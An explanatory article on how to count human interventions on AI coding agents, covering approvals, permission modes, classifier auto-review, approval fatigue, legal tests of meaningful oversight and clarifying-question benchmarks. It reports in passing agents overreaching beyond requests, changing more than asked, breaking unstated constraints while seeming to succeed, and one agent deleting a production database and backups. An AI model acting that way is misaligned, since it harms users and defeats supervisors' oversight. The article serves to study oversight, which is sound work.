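# What counts as a human intervention on an AI agent

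## What is a human intervention, and what kinds are there?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools over many steps. A chatbot can explain a bug, while a coding agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. Definitions differ a little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, requires that an agent perceive its environment, reason with some autonomy and act toward goals its user has set. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it act.

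A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The supervisor is the person who watches or directs the agent during the run, often the user who typed the instruction. A run consists of one or more turns. Each turn begins with a human message and lasts until the agent finishes, stops to ask a question, or is interrupted by the supervisor. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn in early 2026 took about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% took more than 45 minutes.

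An intervention is a human act during or just after a run that may change what the agent does or what it delivers. Neither the opening instruction nor watching the run is an intervention. The definition leaves much else open, so anyone counting interventions also needs a counting rule, a stated rule for which human acts to include in the total.

### Why people count interventions

A good result is weaker evidence of an agent's ability when the agent had a lot of help. If one agent builds a working feature from a single instruction and another needs eleven corrections to build it, both get the same score on a test of the finished code.

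Help can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent completes. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without a human partner, simulated by a language model. GPT-4.1, now an old model, completed 4 of 30 research tasks alone (13.3%) and 20 with the partner (66.7%), so someone who saw only the second result would far overestimate what the model can do by itself. The partner did not help the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B on the coding tasks. It completed 1.7% of them either way, because it could not use what the partner told it.

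One response is to put success and help into a single score. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded sessions of real developers with new agents, and a language model stands in for the developer. They take the share of goals that the agent met, s, and compute

s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where n_real is the number of messages the real developer sent after the opening request and n_sim is the number the simulated developer sent. Suppose the real developer sent three messages and the new agent meets 80% of the goals. If it needed one message, it scores 0.8 × 4/2 = 1.6. If it needed seven, it scores 0.8 × 4/8 = 0.4. The counting rule here is about as simple as one can get: every message costs the same, whether it is a one-word yes or a demand to undo an hour of work.

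People also use intervention counts to track progress. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop alone could mean that people had stopped monitoring the agent, but the rising success rate makes this less likely.

### Six kinds of intervention

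Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button to a web shop that exports a customer's invoices as a spreadsheet file. The developer might intervene in any of these ways:

- An *approval* is a yes or no to an action or plan that the agent has proposed and is waiting to carry out. The agent asks to install a software package for writing spreadsheets, and the developer says yes.
- A *clarifying answer* is information or a choice that the supervisor gives because the agent asked for it. The agent asks whether dates should follow the European or the American format, and the developer picks the European one.
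- A *correction* is an instruction to fix something the agent got wrong, with the goal unchanged. The developer points out that the export leaves out the most recent invoice.
- A *redirection* changes the goal, the requirements or the chosen approach. The developer decides that the button should produce a PDF after all.
- In a *takeover* the supervisor carries out steps of the task in the agent's place. The developer rewrites the faulty function by hand and then lets the agent continue.
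- An *abort* ends the run before the agent has finished. The developer sees the agent rewriting the payment page, stops it for good and closes the session.

Four questions separate them.

| Kind | Who started it? | Before, during or after the action? | What did it change? | Did the agent carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent, by asking | Before | Permission | Yes; after a no, by another route |
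| Clarifying answer | The agent, by asking | Before the step that depends on it | Information | Yes |
| Correction | The supervisor | Usually after, sometimes during | Information about what is wrong | Yes, toward the same goal |
| Redirection | The supervisor | At any point | The goal, requirements or approach | Yes, on a new course |
| Takeover | Usually the supervisor, sometimes the agent | During | Who does the work | Only after a handback |
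| Abort | The supervisor | During | Permission, withdrawn for the whole run | No |

A handback is the return of control to the agent after a takeover. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people sharing a browser with an agent, defines one intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps with the human in control, so ten clicks in a row count as one takeover.

The list leaves out interrupting the agent because the kind of intervention depends on what the person does next. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for an update to a README file (the page that introduces a software project), but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. This was a correction because the goal had not changed and the agent continued working. If the user had closed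 the session after interrupting, the interruption would have been the start of an abort.

The first column of the table, who started the intervention, matters in practice because Claude and users usually stop work for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by users and for the stops at the end of 500,000 turns. When Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to request approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, users wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they wanted to change the requirements.

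Developers' accounts fit this fairly well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 57% of whom reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed. Their main reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). About a third named a risky or destructive command. So developers mostly describe stepping in to steer the agent, and less often to deal with an emergency.

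An intervention of any of the six kinds can also be classed as necessary or discretionary, and as safety-critical or preference-driven. It is necessary if the run would have failed or caused harm without it, and discretionary if the run would have gone acceptably anyway. It is safety-critical if it prevents or limits harm such as injury, data loss or a security breach, and preference-driven if no harm is at stake and the supervisor wants a different result or way of working.

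### How other schemes divide the field

Nobody has agreed on these six kinds, and other people who use the word "intervention" can mean something quite different by it.

In Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation for a toolkit that programmers use to build agents, an intervention is a decision made by software called a handler. The programmer writes the handler in advance, and the toolkit runs it at fixed points, such as before each tool call. The handler returns one of five actions. *Proceed* lets the operation go ahead. *Deny* blocks it. *Guide* sends the model feedback so that it tries again. *Confirm* pauses the agent until a human approves, and is available only before a tool call. *Transform* changes the content before it goes through, for example by blacking out social security numbers in an outgoing email. If handlers disagree, deny takes priority, followed by confirm,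 guide, transform and proceed.

Only confirm can involve a person, and it doesn't when the programmer has supplied the reply in advance, because the agent then never pauses. A log might therefore contain many Strands interventions but no human action.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, starts from the human side. For Herrmann an intervention is something a user does that changes an automated process temporarily, after which the system resumes its normal working. The taxonomy has two rows, one for continuous control (a car that parks itself) and one for decisions about separate cases (a warehouse system that reorders goods). Across these run six levels of mental effort:

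1. The user pauses the process or rejects a decision, as when a driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed.
2. The user takes detailed control for a while, or amends the decision in hand.
3. The user changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation.
4. The user makes such a change in order to see what happens.
5. The user makes a change that applies to a future period or to future cases.
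6. The user intervenes where several processes or cases depend on one another, and has to think about side effects.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions and did not test them on users, so the ranking is best read as a proposal.

The two schemes barely overlap on the invoice task. Approving the software package is a confirm in Strands. In Herrmann's taxonomy, refusing it would be a level 1 rejection, but approving it changes nothing about how the process runs, so it probably wouldn't count as an intervention. The takeover is at level 2 in Herrmann's taxonomy, while Strands has no action for a person doing the agent's work. Level 2 also includes short commands such as "slow down", so it can cover both a brief correction and an hour of hand-written code.

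Aborting a run is the hardest case to classify. Herrmann explicitly excludes the emergency stop, because the process does not simply resume afterwards, and also excludes lasting reconfiguration of the system. The closest equivalent in Strands is deny, which blocks one operation but lets the agent try something else. Both choices make sense for designing controls but would be odd for judging reliability, since a supervisor's decision to abandon a run is important evidence about that run.

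Other schemes divide interventions differently. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and separates interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user takes control of the environment or of steps in the work. HAS-Bench (Wu and colleagues) uses three channels: clarification acts on the input, feedback on the output and control on the action. Either the human or the agent can open any of them. Control includes both approvals and takeovers, which are worth distinguishing. But the scheme also covers a hint that the supervisor volunteers before anything has gone wrong, which the six kinds don't name separately.

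### The two simplest measures

The first measure is the average number of interventions per run. The second is the share of runs that the agent completed without any.

Two agents can average the same number of interventions per run but complete very different shares of their runs unaided. Suppose two agents each finish ten runs and receive ten interventions in total. The first needed one in every run, while the second needed all ten in a single run. Both average 1.0 intervention per run, but the first completed 0% of its runs unaided and the second 90%. Which agent is better depends on the job. Someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight should prefer the second.

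*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first measure. Its system, Reboot, is a team of agents that translates large programs from C to safe Rust over 28 to 90 hours. Six programs took 1, 1, 4, 4, 8 and 11 interventions, 29 in all, or 4.8 per run. On the second measure, Reboot scores zero out of six, even though it needed only roughly five minutes of human time every ten hours.

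Even this careful count depends on what the researchers chose to include. The agents asked for outside help 125 times, and another agent, acting on the user's behalf, handled 96 of those requests. The researchers also left out four small repairs, such as restarting an agent that had hung, because they took only seconds. Including these repairs would raise the average to 5.5.

*CAX-Agent* (2026) uses the second measure to test an agent that automates engineering simulation software. The best of three set-ups completed 93% of 150 runs and had a "zero-intervention" rate of 84%. If every zero-intervention run was completed, about 13 runs were completed only with help.

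Metrics with similar names can measure different things. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, defines its "user intervention rate" as the number of manual corrections, rollbacks and user-initiated interventions within one task. HAS-Bench defines its "human intervention rate" as the share of all interaction steps that the human took. On the research tasks, that share was 19.9% for GPT-4.1, which completed two thirds of them, and 10.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed none. Wu and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's result to the agent committing to its own answer too early, without drawing on its partner.

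The second measure needs the word "completed" because an agent can run without interventions and still fail. In one comparison run, a stripped-down version of Reboot worked for more than five hours with no interventions, then gave up after passing 11 of 83 tests. Some runs also go wrong too quickly for anyone to intervene. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

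## Does approving an action count as an intervention?

An approval fits the broad definition of an intervention because the supervisor could have said no, even though a yes only lets the agent do what it had already proposed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. If approvals count, they can far outnumber every other kind of intervention, but leaving them out may make the same agent seem to have hardly needed a human.

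### What happens at a permission prompt

The language model behind Claude Code doesn't run commands itself. It writes out a request, known as a tool call, and the Claude Code program carries it out. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens in between when the program is in Manual mode:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running a project's tests.
2. The program checks the proposal against the user's permission rules. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the action, and the first match decides. Commands that only read files usually run without a prompt.
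3. If the action needs approval, the program pauses and shows the command with a short description.
4. The user answers, and the program runs the command or refuses it.

A user who answers a plain "yes" approves only the action in question. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that lets similar commands run without a prompt in later sessions on that project. For file edits, this permission lasts only until the session ends. A plain "no" ends the turn.

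The user can also attach a comment to either answer. If the user says no, Claude receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. If the user says yes, Claude receives the comment only after the action has run, so it can only affect what Claude does next. Plans are easier to edit because the user can open a proposed plan in a text editor and change it before Claude begins.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a different rule for when it needs approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It pauses for approval before using the internet or changing files outside that folder.

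In both Claude Code and Codex, a second model can now answer approval prompts in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's auto mode lets most file reads and edits in the project folder proceed without review, and a classifier model approves or blocks nearly everything else. When it blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Codex has an optional equivalent, Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox.

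Some prompts still go to a person. Claude Code prompts the user before any action that the user or the organisation has marked as always needing approval, and Codex users decide whether it may operate a desktop app. Both products also have a mode that skips nearly all prompts without having a reviewer decide instead.

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and newer versions start in it on every plan. Approvals per session probably fell steeply around that time, whether or not the model had improved.

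### One run, many totals

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls while building the invoice button: 16 file edits, 12 test runs, 6 commits (saved snapshots of the code), 4 package installations and 2 fetches from one documentation website. Even if the agent behaves identically each time and the developer never rejects a call, the number of human approvals depends on the settings.

| Claude Code setting | Human approvals |
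|---|---|
| Manual mode, a plain yes every time | 40 |
| Accept-edits mode, which lets file edits through | 24 |
| Manual mode, "don't ask again" for each type | 5 |
| The same, on the next run in that project | 1 |
| Auto mode, if the classifier blocks nothing | 0 |
| All permission checks bypassed | 0 |

The next run needs one approval because only the permission for file edits has lapsed. Under Codex's default rules, the same 40 actions would trigger about a dozen prompts, because the installations and fetches need the internet and Codex write-protects the folder that holds the commits. If approvals count as interventions, this agent completes none of its runs unaided in Manual mode and all of them in auto mode.

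*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The same actions would therefore count as 720 human interruptions in manual mode, but only 3 with auto-review.

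*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, such as "approver". A raw count of approvals mostly measures how much autonomy the agent was designed to have.

The model's decisions aren't human acts, so the correct number of human approvals in auto mode is zero. But a count of human acts also leaves out the model's denials. In OpenAI's snapshot, it would include the three questions that reached a user but miss the four other times a reviewer stopped the agent. A fair comparison between manual and automatic review needs to list the model's denials beside the human ones.

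An "approved" entry in a log may no longer mean that a person approved the action. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets GitHub's AI reviewer approve code changes. Its approval counts toward the number of approvals a project requires before it accepts a change.

The table simplifies by assuming that the agent's behaviour stays the same when the setting changes. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so switching to it can reduce the number of answers users give as well as the number of approvals.

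### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People change these settings as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

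Experienced users probably intervene less than new users if approvals count as interventions, but almost twice as often if only interruptions count. Anthropic's explanation is that people switch from one kind of supervision to another as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

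That is plausible, but the study didn't assign anyone to a setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with agents from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers toward approving each action.

Anthropic also examined tool calls made through its API, the service that lets other companies build on Claude. A human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

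To produce these involvement figures, Anthropic had Claude read each tool call with its surrounding conversation and judge whether a human was involved. Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds because, in a sample it checked by hand, Claude sometimes found a human where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it found no human. Claude can wrongly find a human when the conversation contains a message that a person wrote, such as one the agent is moderating, but nobody is steering the agent.

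Errors in that direction can only inflate the figure. For example, if 60 calls in 100 involve a person, and Claude finds all 60 but wrongly adds 10 more, it reports 70%. The gap between simple and complex tasks could also be partly an artefact if moderating and analysing people's messages is more common among the simple ones. However, the true figure could be higher if a company has staff who review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

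Involvement is also a looser idea than intervention. The 87% doesn't mean that someone approved or corrected 87 calls in every 100.

### How many approvals does anyone read?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. These rates are weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts, because most proposed commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. For example, OpenAI's Auto-review evaluates every request that reaches it and approved 99.1% of them on real internal traffic, but it denied 90.3% of the cases in a test set of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers.

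The better test is how people respond to a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

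This result calls for some caution because the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and because Anthropic published it in support of making auto mode the default. But the testers' stakes didn't change during a session, so the decline looks like fatigue.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look at some requests. The rate is partly this high because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it. A plan describes what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most permission prompts in commercial products instead show a raw command on a single line.

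Even someone who reads an approval prompt may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on auto-approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed choice. In one case, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

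This problem isn't limited to programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that went beyond their requests. According to a summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Based on their own 18 interviews and survey of 115 practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

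### Three ways to count

One option is to count every approval. Each time, the agent stops until somebody comes back to the screen, so an agent that needs 40 approvals can't work unattended overnight, however sensible its proposals are. Approvals are also easy to log, and counting them doesn't require guessing what the user was thinking. This is the right count for measuring how much attention a product requires.

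The number of approvals is a poor measure of reliability, because it can go from 40 to 0 with no change in the agent. It also counts an approval given without reading the request as much as a careful one. If the testers' 13.6% applied to the developer in the example, only about five of the 40 approvals would have come with enough attention to stop a dangerous command, and the rest would only have delayed the agent.

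Another option is to count only denials and edits, because they change what the agent does. After an approval, the run continues as it would have if approval prompts had been turned off. If people deny 3% of prompts, 40 prompts produce about one intervention. This method also excludes approvals given without reading the prompt, without anyone having to identify them.

A rule that counts only refusals as interventions leaves out approvals, even when the agent has proposed something dangerous. Every tester in Anthropic's experiment faced a dangerous command, and this rule would record no intervention at that prompt for 86% of them. Refusals can also fall because the agent has improved or because the user is tired. In the experiment, they fell from 17% to 5% although the planted commands stayed dangerous, so the rule would make the agent look safer as the session went on.

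A denial, like an interruption, can be a correction, a redirection or an abort, depending on what the user says or does next. A count should include each denial once, under whichever of these categories fits, and not again as a refused approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach, which would make denials easier to classify.

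The remaining option is to report mandated approvals separately. A mandated intervention is one that a product setting, policy or law requires regardless of what the agent does. By default, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents run scientific workflows, requires the user to confirm every workflow submission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company policy that requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. These approvals shouldn't count against the agent, since a flawless agent would trigger them too, but they should still be recorded because somebody has to be available to respond.

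This option is the most informative, provided that a denial or edit at a mandated prompt still counts as an ordinary intervention. Its weakness is that the mandate fixes when the agent must ask for approval, but the agent's behaviour affects how often it must ask. An agent that submits the right workflow first time needs one confirmation, while an agent that submits four faulty ones first needs five, and the extra four result from its own errors. One remedy is to work out how many approvals a competent run would need and report the excess separately.

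Reporting approvals separately keeps those given without reading the request out of the reliability figure, but it can't show which requests were read. That matters most where the prompt exists as a safeguard, because a hundred mandated approvals look like a hundred safety checks in the records even if the supervisor clicked through them all. Codex's optional logs record whether a request was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration. This makes it easy to separate human decisions from automatic ones, but the logs don't record whether the user understood the command.

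### What the law counts as a meaningful yes

European data protection law has faced a very similar problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. A company could try to get around the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every decision.

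In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human oversight of an automated decision has to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision doesn't count as a human one.

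The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies similar reasoning to approval rates. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and the organisation can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The regulator doesn't treat agreement as suspicious in itself. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

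Courts have also examined whether people had a real role in decisions they formally made. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the staff's involvement was not much more than symbolic.

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. Permission prompts could have the same problem if they include a risk rating that users simply follow. In their review of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues also worry that agents might subtly nudge users toward approval.

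To pass the legal test, a coding agent's supervisor must be able to refuse the action, understand what it would do, have the relevant facts, and actually consider them. A developer who reads a proposed edit to a familiar file before approving it passes. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py" without knowing what the script contains fails because they lack the relevant facts, even though they have the authority to refuse. Someone who approves a clear command without looking, after 50 other prompts, fails because they didn't consider it.

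This test is borrowed and doesn't strictly apply here, since running a project's test suite has no legal effect on anybody. It was also designed to establish whether a human took part in a decision, which can happen even when the agent needed no help. When someone reads a proposal, understands it and agrees, that is evidence in the agent's favour. Such an approval should count as human oversight, but it shouldn't lower the agent's reliability score. Approval given without reading the proposal should count only as an interruption.

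An ordinary log isn't enough to show whether a user considered a request before approving it. The time between prompt and answer helps a little, because nobody can study a long script in half a second, but a slow answer may only mean that the user was away. Planted prompts like those in Anthropic's experiment give stronger evidence. A company could occasionally show its own staff a dangerous-looking request that can't run, and use the share they refuse to estimate how reliable their other approvals are.

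## Does answering the agent's question count?

An answer gives the agent something it didn't have, such as a date format or a password, so it looks more like help than an approval does. But the agent asked for it, and a good agent should ask when it can't know what the user wants. Counting every answer as an intervention favours agents that guess, but ignoring answers favours agents that ask about everything.

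### What agents stop for

An agent-initiated stop happens when the agent pauses because it needs something from the supervisor. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy lists five common reasons why Claude Code stops. Each requires something different from the supervisor, as examples from the invoice task show.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops | Example | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
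| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Should the server or the browser build the spreadsheet? | A decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | What happens when you click the button? | Work |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Should the export include cancelled invoices? | A missing requirement |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | What is the password for the test database? | Access |
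| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Is it all right to change the invoice table? | Permission |

After Claude grouped the stops by reason, Anthropic staff merged some closely related groups and edited their names. The five shares add up to 92%, so the list isn't complete. The groups can also overlap. A question about which date format to use both offers a choice and clarifies the request, so a different grouping could move some of the 35% into the 13%, or the reverse.

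If the agent offers a choice or asks what a request means, the developer's answer is a clarification. If it asks for confirmation, the answer is an approval and counts under the same rules as other approvals. A request for test results leads to a small takeover, because the developer has to run the test. Requests for credentials are harder to classify, because the developer supplies information, but even a far more capable agent would have needed the same password.

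### How often does Claude Code ask?

Anthropic's post about its study gives two versions of one claim. According to the body, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the opening summary, Claude Code's requests for clarification outnumber human interruptions by more than two to one when the work is at its most complex. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, reposted the summary's version.

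Both comparisons can be true. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asks questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and people interrupt in 7.1%, a ratio of 2.3. If Claude also asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, it asks in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest. Neither comparison means that Claude asks twice as often as people interrupt on tasks in general. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

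By contrast, *SWE-chat*, which uses session logs that open-source developers chose to share, found that users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers were surprised that their figure for questions was so much lower than Anthropic's.

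Some of the gap exists because the 16.4% applies only to the most complex tasks and the 3% to all turns. That difference doesn't explain why interruptions outnumber questions in one study but not in the other.

A likely reason is that the studies counted different things as questions. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which presents the user with structured options. *SWE-chat* labels its example of an agent stopping to ask with the tool's name, which suggests that its rate is based on calls to the tool. Claude can also end a turn with a question in ordinary text, such as asking the user to paste an error message. Anthropic's list of reasons came from Claude reading the sessions, so it would include such questions.

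As a rough calculation, suppose the tool handles only choices and clarifications, and Claude types its other requests as text. Choices and clarifications make up about half of the stops in Anthropic's breakdown, so *SWE-chat* would have missed the other half. The true rate of stops in *SWE-chat* would then be about 6%, higher than its rate of interruptions.

The developers' habits probably matter too. The median turn in *SWE-chat* lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's data, and an agent has less chance to ask a question in a shorter turn. Agents in *SWE-chat* also asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted to understand or test code (2.7%). But even 6.8% is well short of 16.4%, so the mix of work can't explain the whole gap.

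A product change is a weaker explanation. Anthropic's data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and the rate of questions in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, so any update that sharply reduced how often Claude asks questions would have to have come before January 2026.

Product settings can still have a large effect on how often an agent asks questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude asks questions especially often in plan mode, where it explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. When developers build their own agent on Claude and restrict its tools, Claude can ask clarifying questions only if the list of allowed tools includes AskUserQuestion.

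Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured this kind of effect by running five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. On tasks with missing or unclear information, the models asked questions in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so a difference in how often two agents ask questions may mostly reflect their harnesses.

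### Do agents ask when they should?

How often an agent asks questions means little unless we also know how often it needed to ask. Researchers can control that need by removing information from a task.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent needs to resolve. For example, one query asks for "quick pit stops" without defining how quick. The answer to a blocker must not appear anywhere the agent can look, and it must be too specific to guess, which rules out common defaults such as three retries.

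The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. If a question targets a blocker, a language model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies only that the question is irrelevant. The researchers then compute

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the agent's questions that targeted a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolved by asking. An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers in a five-blocker task by asking 50 questions has a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

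These are the results for three models on the database tasks. A task counts as passed if the model solved it in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 45% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% | 39% |

When given all the information up front, the same models passed 86% to 91% of the tasks. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to get or use the missing information, not from a lack of skill with databases.

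Agents also had to start work before they could tell what to ask. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A question halfway through a run can therefore be a sign of careful work.

Newer models have replaced all three, but knowing when to ask still seems difficult. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

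*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, found that agents phrase their questions well but often fail to notice when they need to ask one. In *CONTRA* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in programming, Claude Code had an F1 score of 9.63%, and a method designed to find the necessary questions scored only 19.86%.

These results depend partly on what the agents were told. *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark of incomplete tasks, adds a note to the agent's instructions saying that critical information may be missing and that the agent should use the question tool to get it. Few real users would write such a note. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of action tasks when the user wanted to review things first, but in only 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Many of the questions in the first group are better treated as mandated interventions because the user had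 requested them.

### Why leave answers out?

Counting answers as interventions rewards agents for guessing. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked less than a quarter as many questions as Claude Opus 4.6, so a count of answers would make it look more independent. But it passed 5% of the tasks, while Claude passed 39%.

Some teams may already be measuring agents this way. A guide for software teams from the consultancy VirtusLab defines an *Agent Autonomy Score* as the percentage of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to accepted code without any human intervention. A task is disqualified if a person answers even one question from the agent or fixes the code manually before it is accepted. Guessing instead of asking therefore raises the agent's score only when the guess is right or nobody catches the mistake before the code is accepted.

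Uncaught mistakes may be common. Each *AM-Bench* task has a complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of runs, about as many as with complete information, but every completed run broke at least one of the removed constraints. A user who looked only at the finished work could record all of these runs as unaided successes. Whether an agent should suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned is debatable, but an agent that asked what it was allowed to touch might have learned of it.

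Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers would help. Agents received no reply to their questions in these runs, so the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the agent's average success with complete information. For tasks with a missing goal, average success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. For tasks with missing constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

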